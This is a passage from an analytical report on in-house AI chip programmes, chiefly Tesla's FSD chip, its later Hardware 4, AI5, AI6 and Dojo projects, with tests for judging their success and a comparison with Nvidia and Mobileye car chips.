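TMTPost uses Meta's experience to illustrate how expensive chip errors are, but the cause it reports is a conflict between people. These causes also overlap. When experienced verification engineers leave, the remaining team may miss a fault and need a respin. Architects may also alter the specification late because AI models have changed, which delays the tape-out. In both cases, an outsider who sees only the delay could blame the cost of iteration.

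Companies that end a project, as Meta did with an early inference chip and Tesla did with Dojo, its training computer, rarely publish enough to show why. Several steppings before launch suggest trouble in the silicon, while a chip that enters service but runs only a few models suggests a problem with its software or its fit to the workload. If the company would have ended the project even without the expense and few months' delay of a respin, those were not the main cause.

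### Six tests for the cases

Six questions make it possible to compare programmes that published very different amounts of information:

1. **Did the chip ship?** It counts as shipped once it does regular production work. An announcement, a tape-out or a working sample is not enough.
2. **How late was it against its first public date?** Later dates often include delays that the company already knows about. A company that announces nothing until its chip works will look punctual, so a missing date counts as missing evidence.
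3. **How did it compare with the vendor chip available at that date?** The best evidence is the same model running on both chips, with the cost and power of each. A comparison with the vendor chip that was on sale when the project began flatters the newcomer.
4. **Did it save money after development cost?** Companies often publish a lower cost per unit of work but almost never *D* or *C*, so the answer will usually be an estimate. The number of chips installed is a useful check, because a few thousand could hardly repay half a billion dollars.
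5. **Did a next generation follow?** Managers who know the real costs have then decided to pay again, which is evidence in the programme's favour. It is weaker evidence if they may have continued because they had already spent so much.
6. **Did the company keep buying from vendors?** Continued purchases do not show that a chip failed, since a company may need GPUs for training or for cloud customers who ask for them. They matter more if it keeps buying vendor chips for the very work its own chip was meant to do.

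For dedicated vendors, the third test compares a vendor's chip with rival chips on sale at the same date. The fourth is whether sales covered the development cost, and the sixth is whether customers bought again.

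## Tesla's first inference chip, 2016 to 2019

In February 2016, Tesla formed a team to design an inference chip, and in March 2019 it put the chip into customers' cars. The chip runs the neural networks that interpret camera images for Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla calls it the FSD (Full Self-Driving) chip, and the computer that holds two of them is called Hardware 3.

### Why Tesla wanted its own chip

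From October 2014, Tesla used a chip and vision software from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. On 26 July 2016, Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua told analysts that Mobileye would not work with Tesla beyond the current chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automotive tech firm Mobileye will end its partnership with Tesla* (2016). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that having to support hundreds of models from older carmakers was slowing Mobileye down.

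By September, Tesla and Mobileye were arguing over who had caused the break. Mobileye's Shashua accused Tesla of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" and pointed to its response to a fatal crash in Florida that May, Fortune (2016) reported. In Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye’s comments on Autopilot*, Tesla said that Mobileye had discovered Tesla was developing its own vision software, tried to make it stop, and then demanded higher prices and limits on the use of camera data. Mobileye answered in a statement carried by Just Auto that it knew little of Tesla's in-house work and had ended the relationship itself.

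Tesla's chip project was under way before the break with Mobileye, so the break did not cause it. Electrek reported in January 2016 that Tesla had hired Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, to run its Autopilot hardware. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* dates the design team to February 2016, three months before the crash and five before Mobileye's announcement. The break left Tesla without a supplier for its next computer while its own chip was still years away, so it turned to Nvidia. From October 2016, Tesla's new cars carried a version of Nvidia's Drive PX 2.

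Pete Bannon, who had designed processors at Apple and joined Tesla in February 2016, made the technical case for a custom chip. In Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), he told investors that the team had surveyed the chips and designs available for running neural networks. They found that nearly every supplier was adding a neural-network feature to an existing processor, and that nobody was designing a neural-network processor from scratch. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Bannon asked Musk whether he would really spend the money, Musk asked whether they would win, and Bannon said yes.

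Tesla also had an unusually strict power limit of 100 watts because it wanted to install the new computer in cars it had already sold. The computer had to fit behind the glovebox and use the existing connectors and cooling. Power use also affects range, as the writer Brad Templeton noted in comments quoted by InsideEVs' *NVIDIA Admits Tesla Is Raising The Bar*. An electric car that uses 250 watt-hours a mile and averages 20 miles an hour in town draws 5 kilowatts. A 100-watt computer would cut its range by about 2%, and a 500-watt one by about 9%.

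### The schedule

WikiChip and *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, a post by the engineer James Hamilton on Perspectives, give nearly the same dates. Both draw on Tesla's launch presentation in April 2019.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the team formed |
|---|---|---|
| Design team formed | February 2016 | 0 |
| Design released to Samsung for manufacture | August 2017 | 18 |
| First silicon | December 2017 | 22 |
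| B0 stepping released for manufacture | April 2018 | 26 |
| Chip qualified; full production begins | July 2018 | 29 |
| Full software running; employees' cars converted | December 2018 | 34 |
| Model S and Model X | March 2019 | 37 |
| Model 3 | April 2019 | 38 |

"18 months" and "just over three years" are therefore both correct for the project's length, because the first ends at tape-out and the second when customers got the chip. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues gave a shorter figure at the Hot Chips conference in August 2019, of 14 months from architecture to tape-out. Tape-out was in August 2017, so the architecture work would have started around June 2016. Hiring and Bannon's survey presumably took up the four months before that.

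Tesla's speakers claimed first-silicon success for the chip (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). According to WikiChip, the first samples were fully working, but Tesla then made several modifications that required a respin, producing a new stepping. The chip would therefore not qualify as a first-silicon success in Siemens' surveys.

The B0 stepping went from release to qualification in about three months, which is surprisingly fast. The original design took about four months to come back from the factory, and the longest AEC-Q100 stress test takes another six weeks. Tesla may have changed only the wiring and used partly finished wafers it had held back, although a new letter in a stepping's name usually means a full respin. It could also have relied partly on tests of the earlier stepping.

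Eight more months passed between the start of production and the first customer's car. Bannon told investors in August 2018 that replacement computers for all three models had already been driven on the road and ran the existing networks at full frame rate with spare capacity. The full software did not run on the new hardware until December. Design took about half of the 37 months, and manufacture, the respin, qualification and software took the rest.

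### What is on the chip

Samsung made the chip in Austin, Texas, on a mature 14-nanometre process. According to WikiChip, Tesla chose that process for its cost and the availability of ready-made circuit blocks. The chip measures 260 square millimetres and has about 6 billion transistors. Two identical neural units do nearly all the neural networks' arithmetic. Twelve Arm processor cores handle general computing, and a small graphics core does light processing of the networks' results.

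Each neural unit has a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers. A multiplier can do one multiplication and one addition at every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, so the peak rate is

96 × 96 × 2 operations × 2 billion ticks per second = 36.9 TOPS

Each chip has two units and reaches 73.7 TOPS, so the computer's two chips together reach about 147. Tesla rounded each unit down to 36 TOPS and so advertised a total of 144.

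The grid multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds the products to running totals that have more bits. Tesla converts its networks to 8-bit numbers before sending them to cars, so the grid doesn't need to handle other input formats. Whole-number arithmetic saves power. By WikiChip's figures, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about nine times as much energy as adding two 32-bit whole numbers.

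WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* explains that the unit broadcasts a row of picture data and a column of weights across the whole grid, and that each multiplier keeps its own running total. The grid looks like a systolic array, but its multipliers do not pass numbers to their neighbours. With 96 values and 96 weights, one byte each, 192 bytes supply 9,216 multiplications. If every multiplier needed its own pair of numbers, the unit would have to read about 37 trillion bytes a second.

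Even with this sharing, external memory would be too slow, because Tesla used LPDDR4, a cheap and conventional type that delivers 68 billion bytes a second to the whole chip. Each neural unit therefore has 32 megabytes of SRAM, from which it can read up to 384 bytes per tick, or 768 billion bytes a second. One camera frame, at 1,280 by 960 pixels and three bytes a pixel, takes up less than 4 megabytes, so the unit can keep a frame and its intermediate results in SRAM while software fetches the next weights. Hamilton found this the most interesting part of the design, because the obvious alternative, HBM, was expensive. Relying on SRAM also makes the chip less suited to models that don't fit in it. A language model too big for the SRAM, generating text for one user, would use about 0.2% of the chip's peak arithmetic capacity.

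The unit processes one frame at a time. Collecting a batch of eight frames from a camera that delivers 30 a second would make the first frame wait 0.23 seconds, during which a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres. Tesla wanted the multipliers to be about 80% busy even without batches, and WikiChip Fuse reports that they are usually at least that busy.

Convolutions and closely related operations make up 99.7% of the work. If every operation took equally long and Tesla had made only these a hundred times faster, the remaining 0.3% would have taken up about 23% of the new running time. Tesla therefore also added hardware for pooling, which shrinks a picture by combining neighbouring values, and for converting results back to 8 bits.

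Each car has two chips for safety. They have separate power supplies, memory and operating systems, and both receive images from all the cameras. Each chip makes its own plan for the car, and a safety processor checks that the plans match before the car acts on them. Tesla's engineers said at Hot Chips that if the plans disagree, the computer can drop that frame because the next one follows so soon. The software can also give the two chips different work, but this duplication is then lost.

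### How a narrow design saved time

Tesla designed only the neural units from scratch. It bought the processor and graphics cores, the camera-image processor, the video encoder, the memory controller, and the network that connects these blocks. Bannon and colleagues say that "choosing proven IPs", meaning licensed blocks that already worked, helped them meet a short schedule. It let the engineers concentrate on the neural units, which nobody had built before.

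They also kept the neural unit simple. It has eight instructions, including "stop", and a single instruction can describe an entire convolution. Fewer instructions mean fewer combinations to verify. The unit runs on one clock, which avoids the faults that occur when signals pass between circuits running at different speeds. The chip uses two copies of a medium-sized unit, so Tesla had to design and check it only once. Its engineers said at Hot Chips that this size was the easiest to lay out.

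Tesla was also the only customer, so it knew what its networks looked like and did not have to support other companies' number formats or old programs. It could also leave complex work to its own compiler, which rearranges data in advance so that the memory circuits can stay simple. Early on, when the team had no emulator, it ran its networks on Verilator, a free simulator that it found to be 50 times as fast as commercial ones.

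The mature process let Tesla use blocks that suppliers had already proved on it, and spared Tesla from designing against rules that the foundry was still revising. Tesla also avoided the shortages that hold up many AI chips today, because its chip needed no HBM or advanced packaging and took up little of the factory's capacity. Around 230 chips of this size fit on a wafer, so Tesla needed roughly 60 wafers a week for the 7,000 cars a week it was aiming for in mid-2018, or somewhat more after discarding faulty chips. *Tesla Drives into Chip Design* (McLellan, 2019) puts the Austin factory's volume at around 50,000 wafers a month, so Tesla needed less than 1% of it.

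Nobody outside Tesla can say how many months each of these choices saved, and the team's experience probably mattered as much as any of them. This was Tesla's first chip, but Bannon had been designing computers since 1984 and had led the design of an iPhone processor. Harry Foster's warning about companies that bring software habits to their first chip hardly applies to this team.

One drawback of the bought blocks was their power use. WikiChip Fuse estimates that the neural units use slightly over 40% of the chip's power, and McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, puts their share of the whole computer's power at about 20%. By either figure, most of the 72 watts went to other hardware. The narrow scope was also a drawback because Tesla's later driving software outgrew the chip.

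### The 21-fold gain and Nvidia's reply

*Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer* (Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new computer processes up to 2,300 frames a second, 21 times as many as Tesla's previous hardware, implying about 110 for the old computer. Power rose from 57 watts to 72, so throughput per watt grew about 17-fold.

Tesla made these measurements on its own network, which is reasonable for a chip with one purpose, but the Nvidia baseline is less reliable. In August 2018 Musk had said that the Nvidia hardware processed 200 frames a second and the new computer more than 2,000, about a tenfold gain. Tesla's claimed advantage later doubled, mainly because the old computer's score had almost halved, though the network may have changed between the two tests.

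The age of the old computer matters more, because Tesla started installing the Drive PX 2 in October 2016, 29 months before the new chip reached customers. If vendors double the work they deliver per dollar every two years, as the earlier cost calculations assumed, an Nvidia product from March 2019 would have been about 2.3 times as good as the one Tesla replaced. That would cut the new chip's advantage from 21 times to about 9, or from Musk's ten to about 4. McLellan made the same objection in April 2019, warning that companies often compare a new design with a rival's previous generation.

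At the launch, Tesla also compared its computer with a newer Nvidia product, the Xavier chip, citing 144 TOPS for its own computer and 21 for Xavier, according to VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* (2019). Nvidia objected almost at once. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, Csongor wrote that Xavier delivers 30 TOPS and that a single Xavier is meant for driver assistance. Csongor argued that the fair comparison was with Pegasus, a 320 TOPS self-driving computer with two Xaviers and two larger GPUs, and mentioned that Xavier's successor, Orin, was on its way.

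Nvidia was right about peak arithmetic performance but left out power consumption. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia unveils post-Volta GPUs powering the Drive PX Pegasus board* gives 500 watts for Pegasus, five times Tesla's limit.

| Hardware | Peak (TOPS) | Power (watts) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 3 (two chips) | 144 | 72 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia Xavier (one chip) | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia Pegasus (two Xaviers, two GPUs) | 320 | 500 | 0.6 |

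The table's comparison somewhat favours Tesla, because the 72 watts is the power its computer used while running Tesla's software, whereas the Nvidia figures are rated power. Even at the full 100 watts, Tesla's computer would deliver 1.4 TOPS per watt. The 144 TOPS also include the second chip, which normally repeats the work of the first. McLellan considered half that figure a more accurate measure of the computing power available for driving.

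Tesla's requirements give a more useful comparison than the totals. It wanted two independent chips with at least 50 TOPS each, in a computer that used less than 100 watts. Two Xaviers would have met the power limit but offered only 30 TOPS each. Pegasus was fast enough, and Lincoln Daily News' *NVIDIA unveils next-generation chip for fully autonomous* reported that Nvidia had promised it to carmakers for development by mid-2018. But it would have overheated in the space behind the glovebox, so neither Nvidia product in the dispute met Tesla's needs. However, a carmaker designing a new model could have allowed for more power and cooling, and Hamilton thought the two companies' products were close enough that either could go into a good self-driving car.

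### Cost and the six tests

In August 2018 Musk said the new computer cost the same as the old one. A year later, at Hot Chips, Bannon and colleagues put it at 80% of the old one's cost. These figures appear to cover the cost of making each additional computer, since Tesla did not publish the development cost.

If the old computer cost $1,000 and the chip cost $100 million to develop, both assumptions, a 20% saving would be $200 per car, and Tesla would break even at 500,000 cars. At 7,000 cars a week, that would take about 16 months. But the old computer was too slow for the networks Tesla wanted to run, so without its own chip Tesla would have needed a faster computer. If that had cost $1,500, Tesla would have saved $700 per car and broken even in about five months. On the fourth of the six tests, the chip probably saved money after development costs, though only Tesla could confirm it.

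The chip has run driver-assistance software in customers' cars since March 2019, in line with Bannon's statement in August 2018 that it would be in cars the following year. Meeting that date is weak evidence of good planning, because Tesla had kept the project largely quiet until the chips were working and in production. Musk's predictions about what cars would do with the chip did not come true. He said at the launch that Teslas might be able to drive themselves by the end of 2019, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla full self-driving computer revealed*, and Tech Monitor reported a forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020.

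Compared with vendor chips of the same period, Tesla's chip was roughly twice as efficient as Xavier on peak figures but had far lower total throughput than Pegasus. No outsider published a test of the same driving network on all three, so the size of Tesla's advantage in actual use remains unknown.

McLellan reported in April 2019 that Tesla had started designing its second chip about a year earlier, before any customer had used the first. The team also kept working after a change of leader. Keller left for Intel in April 2018, the month Tesla released the B0 stepping, and Bannon took over, according to Fortune (2018).

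Tesla stopped buying Nvidia's computers for its new cars and used its own chip instead, as planned. Musk had announced the replacement in August 2018, while calling himself "a big fan of Nvidia" (Fortune, 2018).

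## Tesla's later chips and Dojo

Tesla fitted Hardware 3 to about four million cars between 2019 and 2023. It sold some of the buyers a software package, also called Full Self-Driving (FSD), promising that the car would one day drive without supervision. Hardware 3 proved too weak for that. Its successor, Hardware 4, reached customers in early 2023 and was still the computer in new Teslas in December 2026. By then Tesla had moved its next inference chip, AI5, from cars to robots, and had closed and restarted Dojo, a project to build its own training computers.

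### How Hardware 3 aged

At its rated speeds, a Hardware 3 chip performs 73.7 trillion operations a second and reads 68 billion bytes a second from external memory, or about 1,080 operations for each byte read. This ratio suited the convolutional networks of 2019, which relied mostly on SRAM.

A larger network has to read its weights from external memory for every frame. Reading a billion one-byte weights takes about 15 milliseconds, nearly half of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. If the network used each weight only once per frame, the arithmetic would take 0.03 milliseconds, so faster multipliers would not help. Splitting the network between the computer's two chips would help, but would sacrifice the safety check between them.

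At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said Hardware 3's memory bandwidth was effectively about an eighth of Hardware 4's, although the design called for a third, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He blamed a licensed block in the chip's network controller and likened the problem to a hardware defect, but did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found the problem. An eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth is 28 billion bytes a second, about 40% of the figure Tesla published for Hardware 3 in 2019. At that speed, reading a billion weights takes 36 milliseconds, longer than the gap between frames.

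Tesla designed its first chip quickly partly because it bought the network that connects the chip's blocks, but if Musk's account is right, that network carried too few messages per second. Tests can confirm that every message arrives intact without detecting this kind of fault. The early neural networks used external memory so little that they might not have exposed it, and the B0 respin did not fix it.

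The fault probably does not explain everything. Even at the full 68 billion bytes a second, Hardware 3 would have less than a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth. By December 2026, Tesla had not released unsupervised driving to customers with Hardware 4 either. Tesla's earlier explanation was that self-driving needed more computing power than the company had expected.

Electrek notes that Musk admitted in 2025 that Hardware 3 could not deliver unsupervised driving. On the April 2026 earnings call, he gave memory bandwidth as the reason, according to *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026). Hardware 3 cars had already fallen behind in software by December 2024, when version 13 of FSD ran only on Hardware 4. In June 2026, they began receiving "v14 Lite", a reduced version that needs a supervising driver. Tesla started releasing version 15 in North America that November.

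Tesla announced a retrofit for these owners in April 2026 but later changed its offer. On its October earnings call, it skipped a question about free upgrades that shareholders had ranked fifth, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). In December, Musk said that owners would get either a discount or a transfer of their FSD package, without giving terms. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) says the discount is for FSD buyers who switch to a new car, and Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026) concludes that the retrofit is practically no longer an option. A standard Hardware 4 computer would in any case be hard to install in the older cars, because its casing is marked for 160 watts and Tesla designed Hardware 3 for a space that allowed 100.

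Some owners have gone to court or are preparing to:

- **Austria:** Two law firms representing hundreds of owners were preparing a suit over Hardware 3 in November 2026, according to trend's *Tesla droht Klage in Österreich* (2026).
- **United States:** In October an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports.
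- **Australia:** A class action that also covers braking and battery range had reached no settlement by August 2026, according to Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025).

Compensating owners could cancel out any money Tesla saved with its first chip. The earlier example assumed a saving of $200 per car, or $800 million over four million cars. Giving one owner in ten a $2,000 discount would cost Tesla the same amount. But much of this cost would come from Tesla's promise to buyers, and a carmaker that had made the same promise about a bought chip could face it too.

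### Hardware 4

Tesla's second chip took nearly five years to reach customers after design began around 2018, compared with about three years for the first. Samsung makes it on a 7-nanometre process. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) describes a design very similar to the first chip's. It has three neural units instead of two, each with the same 96 by 96 grid of multipliers, and a slightly faster clock of 2.2 gigahertz. Each chip reaches 121.7 TOPS.

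Tesla changed the memory more, replacing the LPDDR4 with 16 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type common in graphics cards. It delivers 224 billion bytes a second, so reading a billion one-byte weights takes 4.5 milliseconds. Bandwidth more than tripled while peak arithmetic rose by 65%, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth fell to about 540 operations per byte. More than three years before Musk described the fault, Patel and Kostovic inferred from this shift that Hardware 3 had trouble keeping its multipliers busy.

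Musk has called Hardware 4 three to eight times as powerful as Hardware 3. Published bandwidth rose roughly threefold, but the increase in arithmetic throughput matches neither figure. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Tesla FSD Computer HW4.0 1960600 Automotive* found that Hardware 4 cost about 32% more to manufacture than Hardware 3.

Tesla needed about six months to get its camera-based driving software working in cars with Hardware 4, and the software then ran as if on Hardware 3. It shrank the pictures from the new 5-megapixel cameras to suit networks built for 1.2-megapixel ones. Tesla first used the full resolution in version 13.2.1, in December 2024, almost two years after the first deliveries. One likely reason is that Tesla still had millions of older cars to support, and a network that runs on both computers has to fit the weaker one.

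### AI5 moves from cars to robots

Musk announced AI5 at Tesla's annual meeting in June 2024. He promised it for the second half of 2025, according to Electrek, or January 2026, according to other accounts.

| Date | Event | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Musk announces AI5 | Second half of 2025, or January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Musk calls the design finished | End of 2026 |
| November 2025 | Tesla revises the schedule | Volume production in mid-2027 |
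| January 2026 | Musk calls the design almost done | Early 2027 |
| 15 April 2026 | Musk announces the tape-out | Volume production in mid-2027 |
| 22 April 2026 | Musk says cars will not use AI5 | No new date |
| July 2026 | Samsung version tapes out | No new date |
| 21 October 2026 | Musk updates investors | In robots around April 2027 |

Most of the delay came before any foundry had the finished design. Volume production usually starts 12 to 18 months after tape-out, so Tesla needed to tape out AI5 between June and December 2024 to have it in cars by the end of 2025. It did so 16 to 22 months late. Musk called the design finished in July 2025, nine months before tape-out. He may have meant that the RTL was complete, since layout and final checks can take most of a year.

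Tesla also chose to have two foundries make the chip, TSMC on a 3-nanometre process and Samsung on a 2-nanometre process, so its engineers had to do the layout and sign-off twice. Using both gives Tesla an alternative if one foundry has problems. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, dates the Samsung tape-out to July, several months after TSMC's.

A week after the first tape-out, Musk told investors that AI5 would go into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot and the company's training clusters. He argued that Hardware 4 was enough to make FSD much safer than a human driver. The plan reversed a January statement that AI5 would be the last new computer Tesla put in cars.

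Power consumption may have played a part. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) puts AI5's power consumption at 250 to 800 watts, depending on its use. In the earlier example of an electric car that draws 5 kilowatts in town, an 800-watt computer would cut driving range by about 14%, compared with 3% for Hardware 4. Moving the chip to robots also means Tesla does not have to stockpile boards for its car production lines.

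According to 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Tesla said on the October earnings call that Optimus would get AI5 around April 2027 and that the chip had about ten times the computing power of Hardware 4. If Tesla keeps to that date, the first robots will have the chip a year after tape-out. Musk has also claimed a 40-fold gain, combining eight times the computing power with a five-fold gain from optimising the silicon. Nobody outside Tesla has published a measurement of either figure.

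### The chip that was to replace Hardware 4

Sources disagree about whether Tesla put an interim computer called AI4.5 into cars. Some Model Ys built in late December 2025 contained parts labelled 4.5. Tesla said in January 2026 that the label was a mistake, but Electrek wrote in April that Tesla had quietly introduced the computer in the Model Y.

In April 2026 Musk described a planned AI4.5, an upgrade to Hardware 4 with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16 and about 10% more arithmetic and bandwidth. Production was to begin in mid-2027, so this chip can't have been in cars in 2025, and the name seems to have been used for two different things.

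The planned upgrade, which would have doubled memory capacity but added only 10% more bandwidth, would have done little for a single large network. At 30 frames a second, Hardware 4 can read about 7.5 gigabytes per frame, less than half of what its memory holds. The upgraded chip could have read only 10% more weights per frame, though the extra capacity would have let Tesla store more networks or a longer record of recent frames.

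In December 2026 The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned AI4.5. According to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, the reason given was that the chip could not move data fast enough after Tesla switched to LPDDR5X, a phone memory, to save energy. Hardware 4's memory connection is 128 bits wide. At that width, fast LPDDR5X running at roughly 10.7 billion bits a second per data line would deliver about 171 billion bytes a second, a quarter less than the GDDR6 it was replacing. A wider connection would take up more of the chip's edge.

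According to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026), Musk had said ten days before the report that high memory prices had forced Tesla to cut the planned capacity to 24 gigabytes. He also said that memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of Hardware 4. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation.

Tesla has not settled on a successor to Hardware 4, its car computer from 2023. The company is studying how to adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars, which may require extra safety features. 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻？* (2026) adds that Tesla could also use a simplified low-power version. Musk maintains that Hardware 4 is good enough. Owners should be able to judge that in 2027, since Tesla expects to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars around the second quarter of that year.

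### AI6 and the nine-month cycle

In July 2025 Tesla announced a contract, running until 2033, for Samsung to make AI6 on a 2-nanometre process. Electrek reported in early 2026 that Samsung's low yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, had delayed AI6 by about six months, to the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. By November the expected launch was 2029 to 2030, according to 快科技. Tesla has not explained the difference, which may reflect different assumptions rather than a new delay.

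Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reports that Tesla expects AI6, now called SI6, to have 80 times the computing performance of Hardware 4. Published estimates put this at 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS, but they are based on Musk's claim that Hardware 4 is three to eight times as powerful as Hardware 3. Patel and Kostovic calculated 121.7 TOPS for Hardware 4 from the chip's multipliers, and 80 times that is about 9,700 TOPS.

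Musk has also suggested a nine-month design cycle for later generations, which Electrek calls unheard of for a major change of architecture. If AI6 followed AI5's first tape-out by nine months, it would tape out in January 2027 and reach volume production in the first half of 2028. A launch in 2029 or 2030 would be later than that schedule. Tesla has been much slower so far, averaging more than four years between tape-outs from its first inference chip in August 2017 to its third in April 2026.

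If each chip took three years, Tesla could still release one every nine months by working on four at once. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) mentions plans for AI7, AI8 and AI9, so Tesla may intend something like this. Tesla would then need far more engineers, or tools that save them a great deal of time.

### Dojo

Dojo was meant to train Tesla's driving networks on video from its cars. Patel and Kostovic explain that convolutional networks use GPUs inefficiently during training, and that Nvidia was increasingly optimising its chips for transformers. A company that trained mostly image networks therefore had a reason to build its own hardware.

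TSMC made Dojo's first chip, the D1, on a 7-nanometre process. It has 354 usable processor cores and 440 megabytes of SRAM, but no directly attached external memory. Tesla joined 25 of these chips into a tile that has 11 gigabytes of SRAM, performs 9 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 15 kilowatts. The designers expected very fast links and plentiful SRAM to let the system grow by adding tiles.

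The on-chip memory proved too small. A common training method stores each weight with its latest correction and running averages, which takes about 16 bytes in total, so a tile could hold fewer than 700 million weights even if it stored no intermediate results. Tesla had to design another chip, mounted on a separate card, to connect the tiles to more memory. A tray of six tiles had 20 of these cards, each with a bandwidth of 800 billion bytes a second. The tray could therefore perform about 3,400 operations for each byte the cards could transfer, compared with 229 for Google's TPU v4 of 2021. Work that stayed in on-chip memory could run fast, but Patel and Kostovic judged the design unsuitable for large language models.

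Dojo was late too. In August 2020 Musk said it was about a year away and that power and cooling were hard problems. Tesla planned several times to increase production in 2022 but could not, because of faults in the silicon and the system around it. Production began in mid-2023. That August, Tesla started using Dojo alongside a new cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, and in January 2024 Musk called the project a long shot.

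Tesla reportedly disbanded the project in August 2025, then restarted it in January 2026 as AI5's design neared completion. The timing suggests Tesla needed its chip engineers for AI5, though it may instead have lost confidence in the old design. In its November 2026 roadmap, Tesla gives up the SRAM-centred approach. The next chip, D3, will combine several chiplets with stacks of HBM, much like other companies' training chips. ServerNews reports that Tesla gave no performance figure, manufacturing process or date, and that D3 may be intended for space.

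### The six tests, and where the delays came from

| Test | Hardware 4 | AI5 | AI6 | Dojo D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped? | Yes, early 2023 | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, 2023 |
| Late against first public date? | Unclear | At least 15 months | Six months, possibly over two years | About two years |
| Compared with vendor chips? | No public test on the same network | Too early | Too early | No public test on the same network |
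| Saved money? | Probably | Too early | Too early | Probably not |
| Next generation? | AI5, but not for cars | AI6 planned | AI7 planned | D3, with a new design |
| Kept buying from vendors? | Not for cars | Too early | Too early | Yes, for the same work |

Hardware 4 is the clearest success because Tesla has spread its development cost over nearly four years of car production. But it compares less well with vendors' chips the longer Tesla keeps installing it. Patel and Kostovic calculated that Nvidia's Thor, then promised for 2025, would have more than 15 times Hardware 4's peak arithmetic rate, although the two figures may use different number formats. D1 reached production, but Tesla bought thousands of GPUs for the same kind of training and closed the project two years later.

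Design problems caused most of AI5's delay and probably D1's, which also involved difficulties with power supply and cooling. AI6's six-month delay is the only one that a source attributes to a foundry. AI4.5 is harder to classify, because high memory prices forced Tesla to cut the chip's memory capacity, while the choice of LPDDR5X apparently left it short of bandwidth.

The change in AI5's purpose has mattered more for Tesla's cars than any of these delays. Even if AI5 reaches volume production in mid-2027, as Tesla has planned since November 2025, it may never replace Hardware 4.

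## How dedicated vendors did over the same years

Dedicated vendors also deliver chips late, cancel them and sometimes fail altogether. Between 2016 and 2026, Nvidia cancelled one car chip, delivered its replacement late and had to correct a flaw in its main data-centre product. Intel paid about $2.4 billion for two AI chip start-ups and gained little market share with either. Tesla's delays look less unusual beside this record.

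### Nvidia and Mobileye in cars

Nvidia and Mobileye both supplied Tesla before it had its own chip. The table lists the main car chips they announced from 2015 onwards.

| Chip | Announced | First cars on sale | Peak TOPS | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Xavier | September 2016 | 2020 (XPeng P7) | 30 | 30 |
| Nvidia Orin | December 2019 | 2022 (NIO ET7) | 254 | 100 |
| Nvidia Atlan | April 2021 | Cancelled in September 2022 | 1,000 planned | Unknown |
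| Nvidia Thor | September 2022 | 2025 (Lynk & Co 900) | 700–1,000, by version | Up to 130 for the robot version |
| Mobileye EyeQ4 | March 2015 | 2018 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mobileye EyeQ5 | May 2016 | 2021 | 24 | 10 |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite | January 2022 | 2024 | 5 | About 3 |
| Mobileye EyeQ Ultra | January 2022 | Promised for 2025 | 176 | Under 100 |

Nvidia's peak rates for Orin and Thor assume that half of a network's weights are zeros, which the hardware can skip. Without that assumption, Orin reaches 127 TOPS, about as much as one of the two chips in Tesla's Hardware 4, and the 1,000-TOPS Thor reaches 500.

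Nvidia revealed Xavier only seven months after Tesla formed its chip design team, but Tesla's first chip was in customers' cars about a year before Xavier was. Part of the gap arose because a carmaker that buys Nvidia's chip has to design it into a new model, while Tesla changed the computer in models it was already building.

Mobileye sells its chips with its own vision software, mostly for simpler driver-assistance systems, so the chips need far less power. It has had delays too. In 2016 it promised EyeQ5 for cars in 2020, but those cars arrived in 2021. Mobileye planned EyeQ Ultra as a single large chip for driverless cars, but later built its driverless system around four smaller EyeQ6 High chips.

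Nvidia dropped Atlan 17 months after announcing it and offered Thor for the same 2025 model year. Carmakers lost little from the switch because their 2025 cars were still years away. Thor's delay came much later, after carmakers had planned models around it.

### How Thor's delay affected carmakers

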